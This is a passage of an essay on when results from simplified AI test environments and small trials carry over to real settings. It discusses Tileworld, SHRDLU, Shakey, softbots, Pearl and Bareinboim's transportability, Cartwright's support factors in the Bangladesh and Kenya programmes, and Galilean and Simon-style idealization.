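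Success at Pengo needs an argument for transfer as much as success in Tileworld does, so defenders of small-world experiments could put Hanks's demand to Chapman as well. *Introducing the Tileworld* says that Pengi's design, like Brooks's, builds decisions about particular situations into the agent beforehand so that it need not reason while acting. Pollack and Ringuette found this approach interesting but considered its feasibility in complex domains "an open question".

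### Blocks that don't add up to a world

Dreyfus attacked a more ambitious use of small worlds. Around 1970, researchers at MIT called them *micro-worlds*, and some hoped to reach human intelligence by making them larger and larger.

The most admired example was SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that let a user control a simulated arm in a simulated world of coloured blocks by typing ordinary English. The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026), a blog post about a later critic of the program, gives a typical question, "what color is the biggest cylinder that isn't on the table?" To answer, a program has to find the cylinders, discard those on the table, compare the sizes of the rest and look up the colour of the biggest. SHRDLU could also work out what "it" referred to, move blocks that were in the way without being told to, explain why it had moved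 them and accept definitions of new words.

The blocks-world program benefited from a vocabulary limited to blocks and what one can do with them, so words that are ambiguous in ordinary speech had one meaning. It also had a complete record of everything in its world. According to the notes of a talk by Dreyfus (1998), *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, people were optimistic that moving to bigger worlds would overcome the remaining limits, and Marvin Minsky of MIT claimed that the field would solve the problem within a generation.

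That hope depends on the view that the everyday world is made up of logically independent facts. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart found the purest form of this view in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which, they explain, defines the world as the totality of such facts. If everyday life were like that, a micro-world would be a sample of its facts, and a programmer could add more without disturbing the ones already there. This is true of SHRDLU's world, where a red cube is on the table whatever else the programmer adds.

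Dreyfus argued that ordinary situations, unlike simplified worlds, each depend on a background that people share and never fully spell out. To understand a child who says "that's *my* block", a program needs to know about owning things, and so about lending, stealing, taking turns and minding when a toy goes missing. This knowledge goes beyond facts about blocks, and a programmer could not complete it as a separate micro-world of ownership and attach it to the one about blocks, because owning a toy differs from owning a house, and a child's claim to a block at nursery differs from her claim at home. On this view, nobody can finish one piece of everyday life and move on to the next, because each piece depends on the rest.

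In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he had also argued that people do not seem to recognise ordinary objects by checking off a list of separate, neutral characteristics. Such a list works perfectly for a SHRDLU pyramid, because its shape, size, colour and position are all there is to know about it.

Attempts to move beyond blocks soon ran into this problem. Dreyfus's lecture cites the difficulties Eugene Charniak had at MIT with programs meant to understand children's stories. In one of Charniak's examples, two girls are choosing a birthday present for Jack. One picks a kite, and the other objects that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. Readers understand that "it" is the new kite because they know about presents, shops and the pointlessness of a second kite. A program needs the same knowledge, and it has to find the relevant part among everything else it stores.

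Brooks, in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), described three ways in which researchers tried to move on:

- Some changed to domains that were just as simple but whose objects had more interesting names than "block A". Winograd himself, writing with Fernando Flores in 1986, criticised several such cases.
- Some made the blocks richer. Scott Fahlman (1974) added friction, balance and a variety of shapes. Brooks called the effort heroic, but thought the solutions became so specific to blocks that it was hard to see how they would generalise.
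- Some tried to write down knowledge of the everyday world directly. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum described a ten-year project to enter by hand about as much knowledge as a simple encyclopedia contains. Brooks noted that its early years had gone into looking for a more basic level of knowledge than the planners had expected to need.

This record fits Dreyfus's prediction, but it doesn't show whether the plan was impossible, as Dreyfus argued, or merely too laborious for people writing rules by hand. John Haugeland, the critic in the blog post, also took the stronger view. In 1985 he wrote that dwelling on SHRDLU's particular shortcomings missed its "fundamental limitation", by which he meant the micro-world itself.

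Tileworld's defenders can reply more simply that they never planned to combine small worlds into a larger one. Pollack wanted to learn how commitment relates to the rate of change, much as an engineer uses a wind tunnel to learn how a wing's shape relates to its lift. Dreyfus's objection applies to her work only if the value of commitment depends on its surroundings as thoroughly as the meaning of "my block" does, and he did not show this.

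Language models can now discuss blocks, birthday presents and property law in one conversation. This counts against the view that a computer without a body could never handle ordinary language on many subjects. But Dreyfus's claim on this point in *What Computers Can't Do* was about a "heuristically programmed" computer, one that follows rules of thumb written by a programmer, and nobody wrote a language model's rules that way.

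Language models offer little evidence on the narrower question of whether micro-worlds can be joined, and what there is slightly favours Dreyfus. Their developers trained each model from the start on an enormous mixture of text about nearly everything, rather than building separate models of blocks, shops and birthdays and then connecting them. The success of this approach doesn't show whether joining micro-worlds could also have produced breadth. Developers now train agents in large collections of invented environments, but they usually begin with a language model that can already handle a wide range of subjects. A fair test of Dreyfus's claim would take a system with no such background and train it only in small worlds.

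### Who decides what matters

Brooks thought the hard part of intelligence was working out which of a real room's endless details matter for the task. When the designer of a small world decides that a room consists of four blocks and a doorway, she has done that part before the experiment begins. The program then only has to search among a few labelled objects, so its success is much less impressive than it looks.

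Brooks's best example is Shakey, a mobile robot built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s. It navigated between rooms, pushed blocks where users wanted them and recovered from errors, and people considered it a great success. But the rooms were bare except for large blocks and wedges. The walls were one colour and carefully lit, with dark rubber baseboards that stood out against a lighter floor, so Shakey could correct its position by finding a corner. The builders had painted the faces of each block different colours to make the edges easy to detect. These preparations were largely why Shakey's planner received a tidy description of its surroundings. Twenty years later, Brooks wrote, nobody had demonstrated a mobile robot that could match everything Shakey did in a more general setting, such as an office.

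Brooks thought the builders of Shakey and similar robots had assumed, at least implicitly, that they could solve the problem for unchanging surroundings first and for changing ones later. Nobody ever extended those systems to changing surroundings. One of them, a cart at Stanford, failed when nothing around it changed except the angle of the sun, because the moving shadows caused errors in its estimate of where it was.

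His stronger example was a vehicle that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the early 1980s. It had to follow a paved road in daylight, using mainly vision. The first programs were designed to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path through it, but they could not build an accurate model from the camera images, and some results were "ludicrously wrong". Under pressure to demonstrate a working vehicle, teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon University separately gave up on the model. Their programs picked out the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it, and both vehicles drove successfully. A simulation that supplied the road's shape would have hidden the problem, and the engineers might have gone on improving the path planner.

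This example shows that a simplification can misdirect effort. It doesn't support Brooks's further belief that three-dimensional models are a mistake. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through cities with the help of detailed maps and laser sensors that track nearby traffic in three dimensions. The early teams picked a method that was too demanding for the cameras and computers of the time, and they could not have learned this from a small world.

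Brooks also read the history of computer chess differently from Nate Soares, who treated it as a success for solving idealised problems first. In 1948 Alan Turing had recommended games and code-breaking as starting points because they needed little contact with the outside world. Brooks agreed that chess programs had become very strong, but attributed this mostly to faster hardware, and thought few people would call them good models of human thought. He predicted that faster computers alone would not bring the chess method close to success at Go, which has far more possible continuations and positions that are much harder to score. He was right. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, still searched ahead through possible moves, as chess programs did, but it relied on neural networks trained to judge which moves and positions were promising.

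Researchers who work with physical robots still have to decide what matters. They choose the sensors, and a robot that navigates by sonar will never be distracted by the colour of the walls. Brooks warned in a slide for the 1990 workshop that performance might depend critically on the choice of sensors. He could reply that physical robots still encounter conditions their designers did not plan for, as when the sun surprised the builders of the Stanford cart.

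Etzioni (1993) answered Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots*, published in the same issue of *AI Magazine* as the debate between Hanks, Pollack and Cohen. He accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denied that this required robots, since operating systems and databases are real environments too. He proposed building *softbots*, or software robots, which act by issuing commands to a computer. Softbots take less money, effort and expertise to build than physical robots, and systematic experiments with them are easier.

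A user might ask a softbot to find a colleague's latest report. The program doesn't know which folder contains the file, so it has to issue commands to find out, and other people may move or rename the file during the search. Etzioni reported that developing a softbot for the UNIX operating system at the University of Washington had led his group to study planning with incomplete information and the mixing of planning with action. The softbot doesn't get the free and perfect information that Hanks objected to in Tileworld, and its task doesn't require physical work such as painting a baseboard.

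Etzioni's reply succeeds for software tasks. Brooks could object that somebody has still done the hard part by dividing the computer's contents into files, folders and users. But the designers of UNIX did this for everyone who uses the system, so a softbot will operate on the same division in real use. The reply doesn't support conclusions about a robot in a kitchen, where nobody has sorted the contents into symbols beforehand.

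The remaining disagreement is about perception. Etzioni saw an advantage in software because it avoids "thorny but peripheral research issues", and complained that Brooks's robots drew researchers away from the core of AI and towards the mechanics of seeing and moving. Brooks and Chapman thought that seeing and moving were close to the core. Etzioni did call software a "complementary" setting, which leaves room for robots. Brooks's workshop slides listed ways in which a robot's situation can vary, including whether people have engineered the world it works in. UNIX is entirely engineered, but so are the databases and websites where people now want programs to work.

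## The view that transfer depends on conditions that can be stated

Etzioni's results about softbots can apply to real computers without applying to kitchens, and someone can accept this without having any opinion about small worlds in general. A third group, largely statisticians and philosophers of science, thinks people should approach every question about transfer this way. In their view, specific facts about how two environments differ determine whether a result transfers between them.

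The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim give this view its most precise form in *External Validity* (2014), where they ask when the result of an experiment on one population also holds for another. They complain that writers on the subject mostly list "threats", meaning things that could go wrong, and rarely state conditions under which a result would carry over. They think this is partly because listing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption invites attack, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". By their distinction, Hanks's list of what Tileworld leaves out is a list of threats, and the argument he asked for would have to state the assumptions.

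### A formula for carrying a result over

Suppose a parcel robot's method succeeds on 80% of deliveries when corridors are calm and 40% when they are busy. Experimenters test it in a simulated office that is calm 75% of the time, and a hospital that is calm 25% of the time wants to use it.

| Environment | Calculation | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated office | 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% | 70% |
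| Hospital | 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% | 50% |

The robot does exactly as well as before in each kind of corridor, even though the drop from 70% to 50% looks like a failure to transfer. Publishing only the overall figure would have misled the hospital. With the rate for each kind of corridor, the hospital could have counted its busy hours and predicted the drop before buying the robot.

The mix of conditions can also change which method is best. A second method that succeeds 60% of the time in every corridor would do worse than the first in the simulated office, where the first succeeds 70% of the time, but better in the hospital, where the first succeeds 50% of the time.

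In symbols, the calculation is:

`P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)`

Here *x* is the action (using the method), *y* is the outcome (a successful delivery) and *z* is the condition (calm or busy). A plain `P` marks probabilities in the small world, and a starred `P` marks those in the target environment. `Σz` is the sum over every value of *z*. `do(x)` means that someone makes *x* happen, as an experimenter does. If hospital staff chose when to send the robot out instead, they might favour quiet hours, and its record would make the method look better than it is.

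The formula comes from a statement that is always true:

`P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))`

Every quantity on the right belongs to the target, where nobody has run the experiment. Two substitutions make it usable, and each needs an assumption:

1. Replace `P*(y | do(x), z)` with the rate from the small world, `P(y | do(x), z)`. This assumes that the method succeeds equally often in both environments once we know whether the corridor is calm or busy.
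2. Replace `P*(z | do(x))` with `P*(z)`. This assumes that using the robot doesn't change how busy the corridors are.

The hospital then has to supply only one thing, a count of its busy and calm hours.

The calculation also needs success rates for both conditions. If the simulated office is always calm, the experimenters have no success rate for busy corridors, and changing the weights can't produce one. This is a problem for small worlds, because an experimenter who isolates one attribute often fixes the others at a single level. Pollack's grid, with its eleven rates of change, provides more of the necessary figures than a grid with only one.

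### What the diagram adds

Demographers have reweighted averages like this for more than a century. Pearl and Bareinboim contributed a way to decide when it is legitimate, which they call *transportability*. The researcher draws a causal diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then adds a square pointing at every variable whose causes might work differently in the two environments.

For the robot, one square points to how busy the corridors are, because hospital traffic differs from office traffic. No square points to success, which means assuming that a busy corridor is equally hard for the robot in both places. If that assumption is false because hospital corridors contain beds on wheels and the simulated ones don't, the 40% figure for busy corridors is wrong for the hospital, and changing the weights won't correct it. The experimenters could add beds to the simulation and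 record bed traffic as another condition. Otherwise, someone has to measure how well the robot does in the hospital itself.

Some differences are harmless. If hospital staff use the robot more often than office staff do, the square points at the action. This difference doesn't matter, because experimenters who decide at random when to use the robot have already removed the influence of people's habits.

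Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is applying the results of a Los Angeles medical trial to New York, where people are older on average. If each age group responds the same way in both cities, a researcher can weight each group's result by its share of New York's population. But suppose nobody recorded age, and the only available measure is language skill, which tends to go with age but has no effect on the treatment. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers differ in skill only because they learn the language younger, but it may need adjusting if they differ because they are older. The recorded data can look identical in both cases.

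The same thing could happen with the robot. Suppose the hospital measures traffic with microphones and finds noise 75% of the time, compared with 25% in the simulated office, where all the noise came from people. If people also cause the hospital's noise, the prediction is 50%. If the extra noise comes from the ventilation and there are no more people than in the office, the prediction is 70%. More recordings would not show which explanation is right, but someone could find out by checking the corridor for people.

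The formula also fails if the action changes the condition. Suppose the robot blocks corridors, so that the hospital is calm only 10% of the time once it arrives. The predicted success rate then falls from 50% to 44%. The hospital could not learn how busy its corridors would be with the robot in them by counting beforehand. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a medical version where a drug affects heart disease partly by changing cholesterol. They show that researchers can sometimes work out the effect in a new population from records of how cholesterol varies with use of the drug there.

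For any diagram, Bareinboim and Pearl have a procedure that either finds a formula for the effect in the target or proves that none exists. If none exists, two worlds could both fit the diagram and all the data but differ in the effect, so a researcher would need a new kind of measurement or a further assumption. The procedure is conservative by design, because it assumes that any variable might alter the effect. Someone with good reason to think that two causes add together can transfer more results than the procedure allows.

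### The extrapolator's circle

A researcher still has to find out where the environments differ, which can make the simplified environment seem pointless. Suppose she wants to use rats to learn whether a chemical causes cancer in people. Before she can rely on the results, she has to know that the chemical acts in people much as it does in rats. But if she already knew how it acts in people, she wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this the *extrapolator's circle* in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

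Steel answers that the researcher can know enough about the target to make the comparison without already knowing the result. The researcher first works out how the cause produces its effect in the animal, step by step, and then compares the animal with people only at the steps where they are likely to differ in a way that matters.

One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould that grows on peanuts and maize. In rats, liver enzymes turn it into a reactive compound that damages DNA and causes tumours. Mice get far fewer tumours because another enzyme disposes of the compound first. To decide which animal is the better guide to people, researchers can compare DNA damage in all three species without waiting for cancer to develop. Steel concluded that rats were the better guide.

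Checking a late step often makes sense. If every route to the tumour passes through damage to DNA, any earlier difference between rats and people that matters will change the amount of damage, so one measurement can replace several. This doesn't work if the chemical can also cause cancer in people by a route that rats lack.

A hospital could apply Steel's method to Pollack's finding that commitment helps most at moderate rates of change. Her explanation depends partly on how quickly new options arrive, which the hospital can learn from its existing records. The hospital is more likely to differ from Tileworld in the override, which lets important options past the filter. A hole in Tileworld has a definite value, whereas an urgent blood sample may look like any other parcel. If the robot can't recognise urgency at a glance, a committed robot will ignore deliveries it should have made, and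 Pollack's result may not hold. The hospital could check whether its order forms mark urgency, which is much cheaper than building a robot.

The method depends on knowing which steps are likely to differ. Biologists know a lot about this for rats and people because they have compared many chemicals in many species. Nobody has a comparable record for grids and hospitals. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, an essay on Steel's book, Trott thinks that many difficulties in research on large language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation. The method also gives better support for the direction of an effect than for its size, since two mechanisms can have the same steps but differ in how strongly each step acts.

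### Support factors in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright came to the problem through public policy. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, she criticises a movement in development economics to base predictions on randomised controlled trials, which decide by lot who receives a policy and compare the results. She thinks a good trial can show that a policy worked where it was tried, but that predicting whether it will work elsewhere requires more premises.

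Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie's *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) sets out two of those premises. The policy has to be able to play the same causal role in the new place, and its *support factors* have to be present there. A support factor is something a cause needs to have its effect, as a match needs oxygen to light. If both premises are true, the policy will help at least some people in the new place. This conclusion is weaker than the transport formula's, which gives the size of the effect.

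Their best-known example concerns child nutrition. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, describes the Tamil Nadu programme as one of very few in the world that have reduced malnutrition on a large scale over a long period. In 1995 a similar programme began in Bangladesh with World Bank support. It aimed to make more food available and to teach mothers about nutrition. According to *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012), the Bank based the design on Tamil Nadu's and made little effort to adapt it.

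The programme in Bangladesh did not repeat the success. *Making your policy work for you*, a report of a public lecture by Cartwright, attributes this to family roles there. Men obtain the food, and mothers-in-law often control how the family shares it out, so a mother could learn what her child needed and still have little say over what the child ate.

A missing support factor can greatly reduce a programme's effect. Suppose the programme helps 30 in every 100 children whose mothers control the family's food, and no other children. If mothers control the food in 90% of households, the programme helps 27 children in every 100. If they control it in 20%, it helps 6. This calculation uses the transport formula with mothers' control of food as the condition, and it works only if someone has recorded who controls the food. Researchers could easily overlook this in a place where mothers nearly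 always do.

Hortal, in *Evidence-based policies, nudge theory and Nancy Cartwright*, describes two searches that Cartwright recommends. The *horizontal* search is for the support factors that must accompany the policy. The *vertical* search is for the right level of generality at which to describe the cause. "Teach mothers about nutrition" describes what happened in Tamil Nadu, but "teach whoever decides what the child eats" is more likely to be a principle that holds in both Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh. In Bangladesh, it would have meant teaching fathers and mothers-in-law too. The more general description is the one to carry over, but a planner must find out who makes the decisions locally before acting on it.

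The explanation is plausible, but people proposed it after the programme had disappointed them, and the two regions differ in many ways besides who buys the food. Heaver attributes Tamil Nadu's success partly to intensive analysis before the programme was designed, to strong commitment and to good design at village level. On that account, copying the finished design would have been a mistake even if the families had been similar, because it left out the analysis that had made the design suitable. If the explanation about mothers-in-law is right, the programme should have worked better in Bangladeshi households where the mother did control the food, and researchers could check whether it did.

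### Contract teachers in Kenya

A trial in Kenya provides better evidence, because the researchers varied the suspected difference within the experiment. Earlier trials in several countries had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. These teachers cost less than civil servants and, in theory, kept their jobs only if they did them well. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether the gains would persist if a government ran the programme instead of a charity.

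The researchers chose 192 government primary schools across all eight of Kenya's provinces and randomly divided them into three equal groups. One group received a contract teacher managed by the charity World Vision Kenya, another received one managed by the government, and the third received none. The contracts and timing were the same under both managers, and the same team tested the pupils. The programme ran for 17 months, starting in June 2010.

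| | Charity | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that hired a contract teacher at some point | 86% | 88% |
| Average months with a teacher, out of 17 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Teachers who worked in the intended grade at some point | 94% | 97% |
| Average class size | 61 | 60 |
| Gain in test scores, allowing for earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Gain in test scores, with no such allowance | 0.15 | 0.12 |

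The gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.18 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 57% of pupils. In Bold and colleagues' preferred analysis, the estimated gain under the government was close to zero.

The last two rows show how much the result depends on that choice of analysis. Schools in the government group had higher scores before the programme began. Without an allowance for this, the difference between charity and government is only 0.03, which could easily be chance. Bold and colleagues give good reasons to think that the head start arose by chance, including that the research team watched people assign the schools by drawing coloured balls from bags. If so, the allowance is appropriate. Even then, the difference of 0.16 is significant only at the lenient 10% level, though a related analysis that compares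 each school with its own earlier results is significant at the usual 5% level. The government estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the charity's. The trial is therefore good evidence that the charity's programme worked and weaker evidence that the government's did not.

If the difference is real, the table helps to locate its cause. The government recruited teachers about as often as the charity and put them in the right classrooms, so the two programmes were similar in the steps that are easiest to observe. But Bold and colleagues found that teachers under the government waited longer for their salaries, and that schools where this happened tended to show smaller gains. The government's schools also received fewer monitoring visits, although this had no clear relation to the results.

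The other likely cause was political. In October 2010, four months after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, and in September 2011 they became permanent. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those among them who worked for the government could reasonably have expected to keep their jobs however well they taught. That would have removed much of the contract's incentive. Surveys of the teachers fit this explanation, though Bold and colleagues call it tentative.

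In Cartwright and Hardie's terms, a believable threat of losing the job was a support factor. The charity's small trial had this factor without anyone arranging it, because a small programme seldom provokes a national union. The size of the government's programme may therefore have removed a condition that the original result depended on. Adding schools to the charity's trial would not have revealed this unless it had also drawn the union's attention.

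The change of manager seems to have affected the results more than the change of location. When the charity managed the contract teachers, they produced gains across a nationwide sample that were at least comparable with those from an earlier trial in western Kenya, even though the country's provinces range from Nairobi to remote districts in the north-east.

Governments may still be able to run such programmes with the right arrangements. Bold and colleagues also varied the pay, who did the hiring and whether the school's management committee was trained to supervise the teacher. The best combination under the government was higher pay, a trained committee and central hiring, and schools with it gained 0.53 standard deviations. The best combination under the charity was the same except that schools did their own hiring, and those schools gained 0.81. Each figure comes from only four schools,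 so the exact sizes are unreliable, but they suggest that the government needed different arrangements from the charity. The national programme left out the training, although it was part of the best combination under both managers.

### Who draws the diagram

A sceptic can object that drawing the diagram requires prior knowledge. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their method assumes the researcher already knows enough to identify, at least roughly, where two populations may differ, and that this is more demanding than drawing a causal diagram for one population.

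The worst mistakes come from squares that nobody thinks to draw. A planner who had never considered mothers-in-law would have left household control out of the diagram for Bangladesh. That diagram would have looked the same as one drawn by someone who had checked and found no difference, and the planner would have concluded from the mathematics that the transfer was justified. Dreyfus could add that if everyday situations depend on a background nobody can fully spell out, nobody can be sure of having drawn all the squares.

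Pearl and Bareinboim answer that any principled attempt to draw causal conclusions without an experiment in the target needs similar knowledge, and that a diagram makes the assumptions explicit. A critic can point to where a square is missing, and someone can check. This is a good answer to people who would otherwise rely on an overall impression that two places are alike. It is less persuasive when a small trial in the target is cheap and safe, because the trial may catch a difference that nobody thought of. Even then, the Kenyan case suggests that the organisation that will eventually run the programme should also deliver it in the trial.

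The diagram also helps explain the older disagreement. A researcher who expects a robot to succeed as often in a hospital as it did in the simulator assumes, in effect, that the diagram has no squares that matter. Someone who thinks simulations reveal nothing about real buildings assumes a square on every variable, and Pearl and Bareinboim show that the effect must then be estimated entirely from data about the target. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and people who disagree about one can at least ask which squares they disagree about.

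### Changing the target

People can sometimes change the target until it resembles the small world, instead of learning more about it. Mitchell (2024), in *Small World Behavioral Law and Economics*, recommends this to organisations. He argues that behavioural science has often failed to solve large social problems because its small-world studies rarely capture the many forces behind them. It has done better with specific problems that recur in a particular setting, where an organisation can identify and control the features of the person and the surroundings that matter.

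Mitchell's methods include deciding what information people see, requiring them to follow a set procedure and telling them when they make errors. Suppose a study finds that interviewers judge job applicants more accurately when they ask everyone the same questions and score each answer separately. An employer could try to predict whether this would help in its own unstructured interviews, with their small talk and interruptions. Or it could adopt the study's questions and score sheets and stop the small talk, so that several of the study's simplifying assumptions would be true of its own interviews.

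The United States government was well placed to do something similar when it auctioned radio licences in 1994. Economists had tested auction rules on volunteers in laboratories, and the real auction met their expectations. Because the government wrote the rules for the real auction, it could keep the features that had worked in the laboratory. It could not change the fact that the bidders were companies with far more money at stake than any volunteer.

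People have long prepared environments to suit robots, as Shakey's builders did with its rooms. Brooks objected that ordinary rooms are not prepared this way. His objection would not apply to a warehouse whose owner was happy to keep the same preparations, because the prepared warehouse would be the target environment.

Reshaping works best for those who control the target. An employer can rewrite its interviews, but the Kenyan education ministry could not simply remove the teachers' union. The change can also defeat the purpose. If a hospital closed its corridors to visitors for much of the day, it could keep them calm 75% of the time and raise the robot's predicted success rate from 50% to 70%, but it would have to decide whether faster parcels were worth fewer visits.

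## Whether one attribute can be studied on its own

Employers and auctioneers can sometimes make the realistic environment resemble the simplified one, but most people have to take it as it is. For them, a result transfers only if the attribute they studied behaves the same way when other attributes are present. Pollack measured the value of commitment on a grid because she expected a similar pattern elsewhere. Chapman thought that removing a world's other attributes also removes what makes sensible action possible in it.

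The disagreement is easier to judge with the assumption written out. Let `S(a, b)` be an agent's score when the attribute under study is at level *a* and everything else is at level *b*. In the small world everything else is at *b₀*, which might mean perfect sensors and no traffic. There the experimenter measures the effect of moving the attribute from *a₀* to *a₁*:

`S(a₁, b₀) − S(a₀, b₀)`

In the target everything else is at *b₁*, so she wants to know:

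`S(a₁, b₁) − S(a₀, b₁)`

To study one attribute in isolation, a researcher must assume that the two effects are equal, or that she can calculate one from the other once she knows *b₁*. If she only wants the direction of the effect, the two only need to have the same sign.

An attribute's effect can differ between environments and still be predictable. Suppose a sticky door stops a robot on one trip in five. In a building with a perfect lift, the door cuts successful deliveries from 100 to 80 per 100 trips. In a building where the lift works half the time, it cuts them from 50 to 40. The loss is 20 deliveries in one building and 10 in the other, but in both the door stops a fifth of the deliveries that would otherwise succeed, so anyone who knows how often the lift works can predict the loss.

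An attribute's effect can also reverse. The scores below are invented and compare two agents in a fast-changing world. The cautious agent stops to replan far more often than the other.

| | Planning is cheap | Planning is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 70 | 40 |
| Bold agent | 55 | 50 |
| Advantage of caution | +15 | −10 |

The interaction is the difference between the two differences, (40 − 50) − (70 − 55) = −25. An experimenter who makes planning fast so that she can study caution by itself will recommend caution, but a robot that plans slowly will lose 10 points by following her advice. Averaging over both planning speeds doesn't help, because the average advantage of +2.5 isn't the advantage in either world.

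However, an interaction is mainly a danger to people who don't know about it. If she measures it, she can use it. Suppose the advantage of caution falls at a constant rate as planning takes more resources. It then reaches zero three-fifths of the way from the low level to the high level (15 ÷ 25), and she can advise the designer of any robot if she knows how many resources its planning takes.

### Causes that combine by a rule

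The best reason to expect that people in other fields can isolate causes is that physicists have done it successfully for four centuries. Galileo rolled balls down planes he had made as smooth as he could, so that friction would hardly affect the result. The philosopher Ernan McMullin named this kind of simplification after him. *Galilean Idealizations*, a university handout on McMullin's work, quotes McMullin's description of Galileo's method as "first taking the causal lines separately and then combining them". Another set of teaching notes, *Galilean Idealization Handout* (2026), gives the example of splitting a motion into its components.

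The method needs both steps. If someone throws a ball horizontally at 10 metres a second from a tower 20 metres high, gravity brings it down in about two seconds, so it lands about 20 metres from the tower. Without air resistance, a ball dropped from the same height at the same moment would land at the same time.

In air, a ball's horizontal and vertical motions affect each other. Drag grows roughly with the square of the ball's total speed, so moving sideways also increases the resistance to its fall, and a ball thrown horizontally lands slightly later than one dropped from the same height. Physicists can still calculate when it lands because they know how drag depends on speed. They can safely study the causes separately because they know the rule for combining them, even when the effects don't simply add up. Nobody has a comparable rule for how the effects of deadlines and unreliable sensors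 combine.

The philosopher Uskali Mäki thinks that isolating a cause can reveal a truth about the world even before anyone puts the other causes back. In *Models and the locus of their truth*, he illustrates this with a model of farming that Johann Heinrich von Thünen published in 1826. Von Thünen asked his readers to imagine a large town in the middle of a fertile plain, with no navigable river and a wilderness all round. Mäki lists sixteen such assumptions. Most of them remove other influences, leaving the effect of distance. The flat plain removes hills and valleys, the uniform climate removes differences in weather, and the wilderness removes foreign trade.

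In this imagined country, farming forms rings around the town. Milk and vegetables come from close by because they spoil, and timber because it is heavy. Grain comes from further out, and livestock from the outermost ring, since animals can walk to market.

Mäki argues that the model is true about a mechanism, even though nobody expects to find such rings around a real town. In this mechanism, distance raises transport costs, which affect what farmers will pay for land and therefore what they grow. Von Thünen wrote that this principle "is also present in reality", where other conditions change its visible effects.

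The mechanism is useful if it also predicts how its effects change when conditions do. If a river runs through the town and boats carry goods for a tenth of the cost of a cart, a farm 50 kilometres away on the river bank is as well placed as one 5 kilometres away by cart, so the rings stretch out along the river. The model can predict this because the river acts through transport costs, which the model already contains. But if the government builds roads wherever farms prosper, land use also affects transport costs, and the simple model leaves out that effect.

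In *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, Mäki (2009) allows that a modeller who uses isolation to learn about the real world may fail because the model doesn't resemble it in the right ways.

Till Grüne-Yanoff objects in *Isolation Is Not Characteristic of Models* that modellers seldom isolate anything. An experimenter who isolates a cause starts with a concrete environment and brings it under control, whereas modellers usually make up their assumptions and look for a matching situation later. Mäki had already answered a similar complaint from the economist Robert Sugden by saying that "isolation" referred to the finished model, however the modeller arrived at it. On his view, assuming that people have perfect information serves to remove the work of searching for information, even though it looks like giving them a superhuman power.

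That is a fair description of what perfect information does in Tileworld. But anyone who wants to add the other causes back needs to know what was left out. A chemist who purifies a sample knows this because she removed it herself. Tileworld's designers didn't start from a real setting, such as a hospital, and remove things one by one, so they have no list of what to restore.

### Weak links between parts

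Mäki also mentions the astronomer's model of one planet going round the sun, which leaves out the pull of the other planets. The model works well because the sun is about a thousand times as massive as Jupiter, so the other planets' pull makes only a small difference. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) described a large class of systems that people can simplify for a similar reason. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak.

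His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in a few hours but take days to even out between rooms.

Suppose a building has two rooms of two cubicles each, and heat crosses the partition between cubicles a hundred times as readily as the wall between rooms. If a ten-degree difference between neighbouring cubicles shrinks to a fortieth of a degree in three hours, a ten-degree difference between the rooms would still be about 9.4 degrees by then. After ten days, it would be less than a tenth of a degree.

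Simon drew two conclusions about such systems. In the short run, each part behaves almost as if the others weren't there, which supports studying a part alone, provided the study is short compared with the time the weak links take to matter. In the long run, each part depends on the others only through a total or an average, so one thermometer per room is enough. This supports replacing everything outside the part with an average. Someone who tests a robot for an hour and installs it for a year should check both conclusions.

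Simon conceded that "vanishingly few" conceivable systems have this property, but he thought it common in nature and used a story about two watchmakers to explain why. Each makes watches of about a thousand parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the phone, while Hora builds stable units of about ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. Simon roughly estimated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long to make a watch. Complex things that arise gradually are therefore likely to consist of stable units, with stronger links inside the units than between them.

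This is a good reason to expect that biologists can study a cell, or economists a firm, without studying everything around it, but a weaker reason to expect that an attribute can be studied on its own. A lift is one part of a hospital, whereas the rate of change is a characteristic of the whole building and affects the corridors, the order book and the robot's thinking. Simon found a similar problem in economics, where consumption was so strongly linked to most other parts of the economy that he had to treat it as an exception.

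*Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post, raises a difficulty that the 1962 paper doesn't discuss. In some systems, a tiny difference at the start can lead to a very large one later. If a disturbance doubles every hour, one that starts at a millionth of a degree passes a whole degree in twenty hours. In such systems, even weak links between parts may not be safe to ignore for long.

### Assumptions with no zero

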